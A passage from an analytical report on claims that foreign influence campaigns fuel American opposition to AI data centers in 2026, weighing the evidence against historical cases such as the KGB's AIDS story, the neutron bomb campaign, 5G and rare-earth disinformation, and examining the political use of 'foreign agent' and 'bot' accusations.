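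The original posts claimed that data centers were raising readers' electricity bills, but the new audience learned from the announcement that Chinese accounts were spreading this claim. Some readers may have agreed with the cartoon. Others may have become more suspicious of their neighbors' complaints, which would help the data center industry more than the people who drew the cartoon. No published poll seems to have measured either reaction, so the 3.2 million views are evidence only of reach.

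People can also come to believe that an operation worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign on Twitter may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, giving them a reason to doubt the 2016 result. Headlines about data centers can create the same impression. Walker's Axios article was headlined "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage," although X had described only posts that "could manipulate" the debate. DiResta warned that evidence of an operation's effort is not evidence of its impact, and wrote that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000.

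In mid-May, weeks before OpenAI's report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and allegedly Chinese-backed American leftists were working together to stop data centers. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) noted that the institute offered little direct evidence. Linvill said at the time that his team had not found much.

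Publicity can also help the operators, because a contractor paid to influence foreigners has to show its client results and can present an alarmed newspaper article as evidence. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from leaked files of a Russian company behind the Doppelgänger campaign. The company had presented Western exposés to its sponsors as proof of success. The Chinese contractor also wrote work reports, though it is not publicly known whether any of them cited X or OpenAI.

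This is not a good reason to keep such networks secret. DiResta argues that even failed operations are worth disrupting, because an account left alone can build a following and credibility. Investigators can reduce the side effects by reporting how many people saw the posts alongside the number of accounts, which X did not do.

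## Did foreign campaigns shape earlier disputes over technology?

Foreign governments campaigned in Western disputes over technology decades before anyone protested against an AI data center. Researchers have proved that several campaigns took place, in one case using the files of the spy agencies involved. They have had much less success showing that the campaigns changed opinion or policy, and most of the disputes began without foreign help.

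### Soviet campaigns against nuclear weapons

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead designed to kill mainly with radiation instead of blast and heat. The United States wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany. American newspapers revealed the project in June 1977. The New York Times reported that it would kill people and preserve buildings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*, and the weapon was in the news almost constantly for the next year.

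The Soviet Union campaigned against the neutron bomb openly, in its own press and through the World Peace Council, an international body it backed, and covertly, through agents. The CIA put the cost at $100 million. Robert Gates, who later ran the agency, called the campaign one of the most aggressive covert operations the Soviets ever mounted in Europe. InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* also reports the view of a former Soviet official, who doubted that figure and thought any campaign had probably had broader aims than the neutron bomb.

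Europeans had their own reason to object, since the weapon was meant for use where they lived. Gizmodo Australia reports that 72 percent of British voters who had heard of it opposed its deployment, and that a Dutch campaign drew 50,000 protesters and 1.2 million signatures. Communists helped start the Dutch campaign, but their party won only about 140,000 votes in the 1977 election, so most of the signers can't have been Communist voters.

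President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb in April 1978, which was roughly what Moscow wanted. János Berecz, a senior Hungarian Communist, later called the campaign against it one of the most successful since the Second World War, though officials often praise their own side's work. The timing casts some doubt on his claim. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him on July 22, 1977, that NATO governments wanted the weapon but were terrified of how voters would react, and the World Peace Council did not hold its week of protest until August.

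Richard Burt, a reporter interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* in 1978, thought Carter's view of the allies had mattered most. His account is consistent with some Soviet influence, because the Soviet campaign may have made those allies more nervous.

The argument over Soviet influence was fiercer for the nuclear freeze, an American movement that wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan said in late 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate its demonstrations. His evidence came largely from the FBI. *Soviet Influence in the Freeze Movement*, a memo to Reagan from his national security adviser (Clark, 1983), relayed testimony that KGB officers had asked contacts in the movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and distribute leaflets. A Soviet diplomat had also spoken at many of the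 movement's conferences.

Edward O'Malley, the FBI official who testified on the subject, said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement, according to Time's *The KGB*. Barron, in the Reader's Digest article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, accepted that most supporters were sincere but claimed that people serving communism had penetrated and manipulated the movement "to an amazing degree."

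Reporters read a House Intelligence Committee report as contradicting Reagan. In a White House memo, *Presidential Press Conference*, deGraffenreid (1983) insisted that the report supported him because it included O'Malley's account of Soviet attempts to influence the movement. Both readings had some basis, since the committee had evidence of attempts but little evidence that they succeeded.

The evidence of secret funding is firmer in Western Europe. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote after the Cold War that the service had financed Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who opposed new missiles. NATO began deploying those missiles in 1983 anyway. The US House passed a nuclear freeze resolution that year, but it never became policy.

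### The AIDS story

On July 17, 1983, the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which the KGB used as an outlet, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. Its author, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus in experiments at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Soviets often planted a story in a friendly foreign paper and then had their own media cite it, because Western journalists expected a source.

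The letter had little impact at first. In September 1985 the KGB cabled Bulgaria's security service to ask for help in spreading the claim, and by the end of that year the story had run in 12 other countries, according to *Coming in from the Cold*, a podcast by the American defense research organization CNA. By 1987 the US government had found it in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Germany, made the story look scientific. He and his wife Lilli argued that the US military had used genetic engineering to build the AIDS virus out of two others, one of which infected sheep. A brochure containing their paper circulated at a 1986 summit of nonaligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, and African newspapers repeated its claims. Many African readers disliked the correct explanation, that the virus had spread from primates to people in Africa, because it seemed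 to blame them for the disease. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the accusation on the CBS Evening News without asking for an American response.

This is the best-documented of the campaigns, because the historian Christopher Nehring found the cable in Bulgarian archives. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, which prints a translation, also quotes a 1987 message in which the KGB told the Bulgarians that it had spread the story widely. In 1992, Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part. The role of East Germany's security service, the Stasi, is less clear, because about 90 percent of its foreign intelligence files disappeared in 1989 and 1990. Segal always said he began his research on his own initiative.

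Many people accepted some version of the claim. In a 1992 survey, 15 percent of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that someone had deliberately created the virus in a government laboratory. In a telephone survey of 500 African Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, nearly half believed that the virus was man-made, about 27 percent that it came from a government laboratory, and 12 percent that the CIA had created and spread it.

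Those figures don't measure what the KGB achieved. In 1983, some gay Americans were already accusing the government of creating the virus, according to Douglas Selvage, a historian who has worked with Nehring, in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. African Americans also had reason to suspect the government, since the Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in its Tuskegee study. Selvage thinks the KGB took these theories, added Fort Detrick and spread them around the world, and that American conspiracy theorists then cited the Soviet version. The two surveys asked about laboratories and the CIA but not about Fort Detrick, the part of the story that points to the KGB.

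Selvage also connects the story to South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister came to believe conspiracy theories about AIDS that they found on the internet, including the Fort Detrick story, and their government delayed effective drugs. By one estimate, the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. But Mbeki was best known for listening to scientists who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and if they were right, the Pentagon would have had no reason to build the virus. The KGB's story was probably a minor influence on him.

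### Fracking

Fracking releases gas from shale by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. Russia sells gas to Europe, so it had an obvious interest in European countries not producing their own. In June 2014 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said allies had told him Russia was working with environmental groups that opposed shale gas. He named no groups and published no evidence, and NATO said he was giving his personal view.

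Greenpeace called the idea preposterous. The year before, Russia had jailed 30 people from a Greenpeace ship after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. Officials in Romania and Lithuania, where the American oil company Chevron had met fierce protests, shared Rasmussen's suspicion. That November, the New York Times reported that nobody had produced clear proof.

American evidence is more specific but concerns social media posts. In March 2018 the Republican staff of the House Science Committee estimated that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, had published 9,097 posts about American energy policy or events on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram between 2015 and 2017, or about eight a day. About 4 percent of the agency's tweets concerned energy and the environment, compared with 8 percent for the election. The count does not show how many people read the posts or whether any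 group took Russian money.

The committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican long supported by the oil and gas industry, had made the accusation about money separately. In 2017 he asked the Treasury to investigate Klein Ltd., a Bermuda company that had given $23 million to an American foundation that funded environmental groups. Klein's lawyer had already denied that the company ever received or spent Russian money, and Smith offered no record of a Russian payment.

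The troll posts that the committee studied also came too late to influence the most prominent American ban, which New York announced in December 2014.

### Genetically modified food

The Russian campaign against genetically modified food was largely open. In *Sowing the seeds of skepticism*, Dorius and Lawrence-Dill (2018) examined how RT and Sputnik, two English-language Russian state outlets, covered the subject. They collected every 2016 article containing "GMO" (genetically modified organism) from those two outlets and five American news sites. Daley, in *Russian Sites Promote Anti-GMO Articles, Study Finds*, reports that RT produced 34 percent of the articles and Sputnik 19 percent. Fox News had the next highest share among the figures he gives, at 15 percent.

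The American coverage was mixed, while the Russian articles were almost all hostile. Many weren't about food. One article about the Zika virus linked to a story suggesting that modified mosquitoes had caused the outbreak. The Counter's *Not just elections?* notes that the researchers had not yet measured how many people read the articles. The 53 percent share also doesn't measure what Americans read, because the sample covered seven websites and left out newspapers and television.

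Dorius and Lawrence-Dill saw signs of a coordinated campaign in these patterns, but Dorius told Gizmodo that they had not contacted RT or Sputnik. Sustainable Pulse, a website opposed to genetically modified crops, complained that corn growers partly funded the researchers' laboratory. Lawrence-Dill said that the university alone had paid for the study, and anyone can repeat its count of published articles regardless of who funded it.

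Russia had a commercial motive too. President Putin announced in 2015 that Russia would become the largest exporter of food without modified ingredients, and the country banned modified crops the next year. In London in November 2014, a Russian group launched Factor GMO, a $25 million study that would feed modified corn to 6,000 rats. The organizers kept its locations secret and went quiet in 2015. BuzzFeed News' *The World’s Largest GMO Study Was Launched By Russians In 2014* could not establish whether the feeding ever began. The project may have been propaganda from the start or may have run out of support.

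The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018. Nobody has connected the increase to RT or Sputnik, though it is consistent with a successful campaign. Polling experts told BuzzFeed News that an effect would be hard to detect because so many Americans were already skeptical.

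### Vaccines

In 2018, David Broniatowski, an engineer at George Washington University, and his colleagues compared vaccine tweets from suspected bots and trolls with those of ordinary users. They used 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017, according to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2018). Accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency tweeted about vaccines more often than average users but supported both sides. Of the tweets with #VaccinateUS, a hashtag associated with the trolls, 43 percent favored vaccines and 38 percent opposed them, MDedge reports.

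"Content polluters," accounts that spread malware and unwanted advertising, were much more clearly anti-vaccine, sharing anti-vaccine messages 75 percent more often than average users, according to GW Today's *Russian Trolls, Bots Influence Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018). Broniatowski's team suspected that some were using vaccine scares as bait. If so, those accounts resemble the Facebook pages that invented angry farmers in 2026 more than they resemble a propaganda agency.

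*Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, a later review of research, cites a finding that 77 percent of the bots in the vaccine debate were pro-vaccine, so the bots were not all part of a single campaign.

Vaccines were also a small part of the trolls' work. Broniatowski (2019) noted that #VaccinateUS appeared only 25 times in the more than 200,000 Russian tweets that NBC News had collected. His team did not test whether the tweets changed anyone's mind. Measles vaccination among American kindergartners stayed at about 94 percent throughout those years, so any national effect must have been small.

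### 5G

RT's American channel aired its first program on the supposed health dangers of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, in May 2018. By May 2019 it had aired seven more in 2019, The New York Times reported, and a reporter on one of them told viewers that 5G "might kill you." Meanwhile Putin was urging Russian companies to build 5G networks. The Times had its own 5G project with the phone company Verizon, but RT's programs were public, so there was no dispute about what it had aired.

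In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to mobile phone masts because they believed that 5G caused or spread Covid-19. The industry group Mobile UK had counted 77 damaged masts by early May. The story seems to have come more from a Belgian newspaper than from a foreign influence campaign. In January, the newspaper printed a doctor's speculation that 5G and the new coronavirus were connected, then withdrew it within hours. British celebrities later repeated the idea.

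Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain and found that those who believed the 5G story were angrier and more inclined to justify violence. Jolley and Paterson did not ask where respondents had heard it. RT's programs on cancer may have made some people more willing to believe that 5G was dangerous, but no published evidence connects any arsonist to RT.

### Rare earths in Texas

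The closest precedent for the fake Marylanders of 2026 is a campaign against a planned rare earths plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China processes most of the world's supply. Lynas, an Australian company, had a $120 million Pentagon contract to build the plant. In June 2022 Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, reported that a Chinese network it called Dragonbridge, which other researchers call Spamouflage, had been posing as local residents opposed to the plant.

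The accounts warned of radioactive contamination, cancer and deformed babies, and called for protests. The Washington Times (2022) reported that they illustrated their posts with photographs of demonstrations against Lynas in Malaysia. Those protests, over radioactive waste from an existing plant, were real. The network later targeted two more companies, Canada's Appia and USA Rare Earth, and criticized the US government's decision to speed up domestic mineral production, according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*.

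The campaign seems to have persuaded almost nobody. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* called the attempt to mobilize protests unsuccessful, and RAND's *Enhance U.S. Rare Earth Security Through International Cooperation* (2022) judged that it had failed. The Pentagon took the campaign seriously enough to say it was looking into the matter with partner nations, according to Defense One's *China’s Disinformation Warriors May Be Coming for Your Company* (2022).

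Lynas announced in August 2025 that it might never build the plant. The company had been struggling with a wastewater permit and was still negotiating with the Pentagon. It did not blame protesters, so the announcement does not show that the campaign eventually succeeded.

### Comparing the campaigns

| Case | Best evidence of foreign activity | Was there already a dispute? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
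| Neutron bomb | CIA estimate and officials' accounts | Yes | Carter deferred production |
| Nuclear freeze | FBI testimony | Yes | No freeze |
| AIDS | KGB and Stasi documents | Yes, in rumors | Worldwide coverage and lasting belief |
| Fracking | Troll posts in the United States, no published proof in Europe | Yes | No demonstrated effect |
| Modified food | Articles in Russian state media | Yes | No demonstrated effect |
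| Vaccines | Tweets from known troll accounts | Yes | No demonstrated effect |
| 5G | RT's broadcasts | Yes | Arson, with no known link to RT |
| Rare earths | Mandiant's analysis of accounts | Not over the Texas plant, as far as is known | No protests credited to the network |

In seven of the eight cases, foreign operators joined an argument that had already started. The Texas campaign came closest to starting one, and it took its pictures from Malaysia. The AIDS campaign added the most to what people were already saying, because it supplied a location, a scientific paper and a way to get the story into newspapers around the world. It also benefited from the fact that AIDS was new and frightening, and nobody could yet explain it.

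Eight cases cannot establish how often such campaigns succeed. Investigators tend to find careless operators, and the list omits any campaign that nobody detected.

The campaign against the neutron bomb comes closest to showing that a foreign campaign changed policy. Moscow had a specific goal, worked hard at it and got most of what it wanted within a year. Still, nobody has separated the effect of the campaign's secret part from that of the open protests or the American newspaper stories that came first. South Africa's AIDS policy did far more damage, but the KGB had meant its AIDS story to hurt America's reputation and could hardly have planned for a South African president to find it on the internet more than a decade later.

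## What follows when critics of AI are called foreign agents or bots?

In 2026 the claim that foreign powers were behind opposition to data centers spread from industry groups to Congress and then to the president in about four months. The evidence for it grew much more slowly. One of the accusers is now being sued for defamation, and a Justice Department warning in September made some AI critics fear prosecution for protesting.

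### Industry groups and Congress

In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at a Breitbart News event that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it came from foreign "dark money" (money from undisclosed donors). Soon afterward, pro-AI groups blamed China and its proxies for a barrage of posts they believed came from bots, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. The groups admitted they could not say how many posts China was behind.

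Their examples mostly showed where an account was based. One user was in Poland, a NATO member, and had posted about a prediction by Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock. An account in Africa described water problems near a Meta data center in Georgia, which The New York Times had reported. Two Facebook pages, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life," came from Bangladesh and resemble content farms.

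On June 4, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing by June 18. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, reported that they claimed "strong evidence" of foreign campaigns and relied on two outside reports, one by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and one by Power The Future. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) describes Power The Future as an energy advocacy group that exists to fight environmentalists. The lawmakers also cited the $45.8 billion in obstructed Virginia projects, although that estimate does not measure foreign help.

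Neither report established that a foreign government had coordinated with any particular American campaign. They cited funding, similar messages and shared ideology. The main complaint in Power The Future's *Get the Truth* is that national environmental organizations, most of them American, and wealthy donors pretend these fights are local.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Guthrie first said that foreign adversaries "may be attempting" to influence decisions about data centers, then that Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign." TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the request and called the evidence of coordinated foreign efforts compelling. But when reporters asked President Trump that day whether he was worried that China was funding the movement, he said no.

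On June 10, the day OpenAI published its findings about Chinese accounts, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate. Cotton (2026) acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but claimed that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate public opinion. His two footnotes cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and a 2023 New York Times article.

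The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cotton had "disclosed the Chinese effort." Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee and sees classified information, so readers could reasonably have thought he was revealing some of it. He may know more than he wrote, but the sources he cited were already public.

When six House Republicans sent the Justice Department a similar request on July 21, they could also cite OpenAI's report, which documented one covert operation. They still relied mainly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Fox News for their claims about American activists (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).

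### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah protesters

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is the lead backer of the Stratos Project, a 40,000-acre data center planned in northwestern Utah. After hundreds of people protested its approval in Box Elder County, he claimed on social media and Fox News that the organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government" and called his evidence "irrefutable." He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit over the claims, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

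O'Leary had called critics of the project agents of Beijing, but he ended up negotiating over their complaints. In early June, he said he would shrink the project by 75 percent, which Gizmodo described as a partial concession to local activists and Utah's governor. Republican politicians who had supported the project lost their primaries that month. Nobody has measured whether his remarks made voters angrier.

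His case differs from the others because he accused people whose neighbors could identify them, so they could sue. Burgum and Guthrie spoke about a movement or a campaign, whose reputation a court cannot protect.

### How 200 accounts became 200,000

Only 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X announced in August had posted about AI and energy. Tom's Hardware put the larger number in its headline. That number was correct for the whole bot farm, but readers who knew only that the story was about data centers could easily think all 200,000 accounts had posted about them. DiResta soon noticed politicians using the number this way, which exaggerated the count a thousandfold.

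X made the mistake easier to make by announcing the two figures together. A careful headline would have used the smaller one.

The exaggeration also encouraged people to confuse fake accounts with real protesters. An operator who controlled real American activists would have less need to invent people like "Thomas Jackson."

### The president and the Justice Department

Trump had changed his mind by mid-September. On September 14 he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects this and other posts, including one in which Trump described people who say AI will destroy the world and people who say data centers are bad for their neighborhood as revolutionaries for an evil cause. China may well be pleased when American data centers stall, but that doesn't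 mean it had anything to do with the protests against them.

Two days later, the Justice Department published a warning about two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for foreign interests to register and disclose it. Willful violations carry up to five years in prison, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the country as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, and carries a maximum sentence of 10 years.

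The Justice Department's warning applied to people who act "at the direction or control of a foreign government or foreign principal," according to passages quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. The department said the activities that could require registration include taking part in public demonstrations as an agent of a foreign power to advance its propaganda or other goals. It also promised not to interfere with protected speech or let anyone's political beliefs influence its decisions.

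Klippenstein told his readers that anyone who publicly furthered a foreign power's goals, even at a demonstration, had to notify the government, but he left out the condition that the person must be acting as an agent. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that an agent under FARA is someone who acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that a "request" falls somewhere between a command and a plea. A Maryland homeowner therefore does not become an agent merely by wanting the same outcome as Beijing.

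Klippenstein's suspicion about the warning's purpose is more reasonable than his summary of its contents. The department did not identify any protest, but it published the warning two days after the president called his opponents traitors. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, took the warning as a possible sign of more enforcement. Izant and Turgeon (2026), two lawyers writing for a legal news service, also treated it as unusual in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*. The department advised anyone in doubt to consult a lawyer or request an official opinion, but few volunteers will do either before a council meeting.

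The government closed the team best suited to check its claims about data centers well before it started making them. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that investigated covert foreign influence, and told prosecutors to bring criminal cases only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* also describes a memorandum from that September in which Trump told terrorism investigators to use FARA against nonprofits, Americans living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties if they supported "domestic terrorism."

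### The Singham allegation

The strongest version of the accusation concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai who made his fortune selling a software consultancy. The claim is that groups he funds have joined local campaigns, such as the one against a data center planned for a former mall site in Landover, Maryland. Unlike the fake accounts, these groups have real American members who can attend hearings and knock on doors.

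The New York Times reported in 2023 that Singham had financed left-wing groups in several countries and worked closely with Chinese media companies. He denied taking instructions from any government or party. His American groups have been publishing on AI for years. The Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*, citing the Bitcoin Policy Institute, describes papers opposing restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and articles presenting data centers as part of a "new Cold War." Most residents raise different concerns at hearings, most commonly about water.

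In June, a second Bitcoin Policy Institute report focused on the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that the report calls the political arm of Singham's network. The six House members repeated the report's claim that the party was leading a nationwide campaign against the American AI supply chain. The claim depends on several links, and some have stronger evidence than others.

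| Link | Public evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singham funds American left-wing groups | The New York Times' investigation | Little |
| Those groups oppose American AI policy | Their own publications | Little |
| Activists from the network joined local campaigns | The Bitcoin Policy Institute's June report | How many came, and whether the campaigns would have differed without them |
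| The Chinese government pays or directs Singham | His business and media ties in Shanghai | An order, a contract or a payment |

Cotton asserted the last link outright, writing without a footnote that investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster." The Times article, which he cited for another point, described Singham using his own wealth to finance material that suited Beijing. That would make Singham, rather than the Chinese government, the funder.

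He also wrote that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, a significant portion of it to groups fighting data centers. The six House members cited testimony on foreign funding by Americans for Public Trust, a conservative group that has long criticized the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss for his donations. Foreign funding from Switzerland isn't evidence of control by China.

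The case of Eileen Wang, the former mayor of Arcadia, California, shows how investigators can prove foreign control. She pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal agent of China between 2020 and 2022, before she held office. According to Mondaq's *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty To Acting As A Chinese Agent*, Chinese officials sent her and a partner material to publish on a website for Chinese Americans. She made the edits they asked for and reported how many views the articles got. Nobody has published anything comparable about Singham's groups and data centers.

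Such evidence may yet appear. Fox News reported in late June that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups, and prosecutors can obtain bank records and messages that a think tank cannot. But even a FARA conviction might not settle the matter, because the act's definition of a foreign principal can include an American who lives abroad. Prosecutors could in theory argue that groups acting on Singham's orders had to register, without proving that he takes orders from Beijing.

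The government has failed to prove such a link before. In 1951 prosecutors charged W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights leader, and four colleagues with failing to register the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, according to FARA.us. Prosecutors claimed the center was the agent of a Soviet-backed international peace organization. The judge acquitted the defendants that November because the government had not proved the connection. Many of Du Bois's allies still avoided him, and the State Department refused him a passport for years.

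In Landover, local residents had their own reasons to object, and one resident's petition against the project collected some 20,000 signatures in 2025. The presence of socialist activists in that campaign may be worth reporting, but it does not make the other signatures less genuine.

### Testing the argument

Many of these accusations rest on four premises, each harder to prove than the one before: foreigners posted against data centers, Americans saw the posts, the posts changed their minds, and opposition would otherwise be smaller.

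The first claim is true, though it covers very different kinds of posts. Richards reviewed the examples in Alethea's July report, which The New York Times had covered under a headline about China and Russia seeking to inflame the debate. He found that pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal images that the American broadcaster PBS had aired, and that Chinese outlets had repeated concerns about electricity bills from Reuters and the Times. Much of this material was for readers outside the United States.

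Richards distinguishes disinformation, which is false, from malinformation, which is true but spread to do harm. He thinks most of Alethea's examples don't fully meet either definition. Alethea did not dispute that the material was mostly accurate. It told him that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to.

The Chinese accounts on X reached almost nobody before X exposed them. "Indiana Life" had 44,000 followers on Facebook and probably reached many more people, but its operators seem to have wanted money, and it has a weaker connection to a foreign government than the Chinese accounts do.

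No one has tested whether the posts changed anyone's mind. When Richards asked, Alethea replied that its analysis did not attempt to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest." Yet the company had also warned that such activity, if left unchecked, could stall permits and make projects too unpopular to finish.

The fourth premise has the most evidence against it, because the opposition began before the known campaign. The Chinese contractor's posts date from late 2025 and early 2026. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* described a growing, bipartisan movement that had obstructed projects over the previous two years. Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* covered those findings in the spring of 2025 and described a statewide coalition that Virginia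 activists had already formed.

The movement was already growing when the foreign posts appeared, but they could still have added something to it. Showing that they added a lot would require evidence from at least one place, such as a hearing where residents repeated a claim that began with a fake account. No one has published such a case.

Even if all four premises were true, a council would still have to decide what to do about residents' electricity bills.

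### The case for exposing foreign influence

Officials and analysts have good reasons to publicize foreign operations even when they are small. Voters can't judge a source whose identity is hidden. Waiting also risks warning voters too late. The Obama administration did not formally accuse Russia of interfering in the 2016 election until October 7, a month before the vote, and several Democrats later said it had waited too long.

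The six House members also argued that people who take part in policy debates should not hide financial ties to the country's adversaries. That principle is fair, and it would apply to a group opposed to data centers as much as to a lobbyist for a foreign chip company. But it covers only foreign ties, and FARA does not require American investors in AI to disclose which influencers or local groups they pay.

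Cotton's letter raised concerns about Chinese influence without dismissing the public's objections. He accepted that the concerns about energy and resources were valid and supported "common sense" regulation to protect communities. His evidence of Chinese control was weak, but he did not claim that Beijing had created the complaints. Trump wrote that the opposition existed only because the United States was ahead in AI, an explanation that excludes local complaints such as a homeowner's dry well.

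### The case that it discredits real opponents

Critics say the accusation is a way to change the subject. Tim Donaghy, research director at Greenpeace USA, told Axios that companies blame "outside agitators" whenever they want to avoid legitimate criticism. Elena Schlossberg, who has long fought data centers in Northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was genuine because people all over the country asked her for help. Food & Water Watch called the House letter a disingenuous attack tied to the technology industry.

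These people also have a stake in the dispute, since the accusations target their side. But the polls support their main point. A majority of American adults oppose a data center near them, and no one has suggested that foreign agents reached most of those opponents.

Research on these accusations is limited, and none of it concerns data centers, but it suggests that people use "bot" partly as an insult. In a 2021 study, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people which of 24 Twitter profiles belonged to bots. Participants who knew Twitter well judged accounts that disagreed with them to be more bot-like, even when the account clearly belonged to a person. In 2024, a large study of bot accusations on Twitter by Dennis Assenmacher and colleagues found that users mostly made them to deny that an opponent was human. If people judge posts about data centers in the same way, a report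 of 200 fake accounts will give a project's supporters a reason to disbelieve neighbors they already disagreed with.

Warnings can also reduce trust in politics more generally. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found in survey experiments published in 2020 that Americans trusted an election less after reading that a foreign country had intervened in it, and objected more if the intervention had helped the other party. In another American experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that alarming messages about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to accept restrictions on speech. Readers in both studies were reacting to warnings rather than to foreign propaganda, so an exaggerated warning could cause some of the harm that propagandists intend.

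### "Russian bots" after 2016

Americans had a similar argument after the 2016 election. Russia had interfered, and in February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians connected with a troll farm in St. Petersburg. But many people also began using "Russian bots" for opponents who were neither Russian nor automated.

One source of the confusion was Hamilton 68, a website that tracked about 600 Twitter accounts it linked to Russian influence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, the research group that created the site, did not publish the list and said some of the accounts belonged to real people who chose to spread Russian themes. In January 2018 journalists used the site to report that Russian bots were promoting #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag supporting a Republican memo critical of the FBI. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, then asked Twitter and Facebook to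 investigate.

Internal emails published in 2023 showed that Twitter's staff had identified the accounts on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary conservatives. The alliance replied that the press had misunderstood its site. The site's caveats were lost as its findings passed from researchers to headlines to politicians, much as the number 200 was eight years later.

The same suspicion hurt left-wing activists. In July 2018 Facebook removed a page called "Resisters," which it suspected had ties to the Russian troll farm, along with the page's event for a protest against white nationalists in Washington. Real local groups helping to organize the protest complained that Facebook had made a genuine demonstration look like a Russian trick, and they held the protest anyway.

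Opponents of a campaign can also fake foreign support for it. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, Twitter accounts with Russian names suddenly began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and the press noticed. A year later The New York Times obtained an internal report in which people working to defeat Moore claimed to have planted the idea that a Russian botnet was supporting him. One of those involved called the project a small experiment, and there is no evidence that it decided the election. But anyone who wanted to discredit a local campaign against a data center could try the same thing by buying it foreign followers.

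## Which policies did public opposition change?

In 2026, public opposition changed what developers could build in dozens of American towns and pushed governors and technology companies to make concessions on electricity. It had much less influence on the laws that govern AI models, which came mostly from legislators, experts and companies who were arguing about safety before most voters had an opinion on data centers.

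### How a complaint becomes a rule

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is a well-known account of why governments act on some problems and neglect others. It is about focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and known to officials and the public at about the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress took less than 18 months to pass an oil spill law it had been debating for 14 years. Birkland found that such events matter most when organized groups are ready to use them. Few groups lobby about hurricanes, so even very destructive ones led to less new policy.

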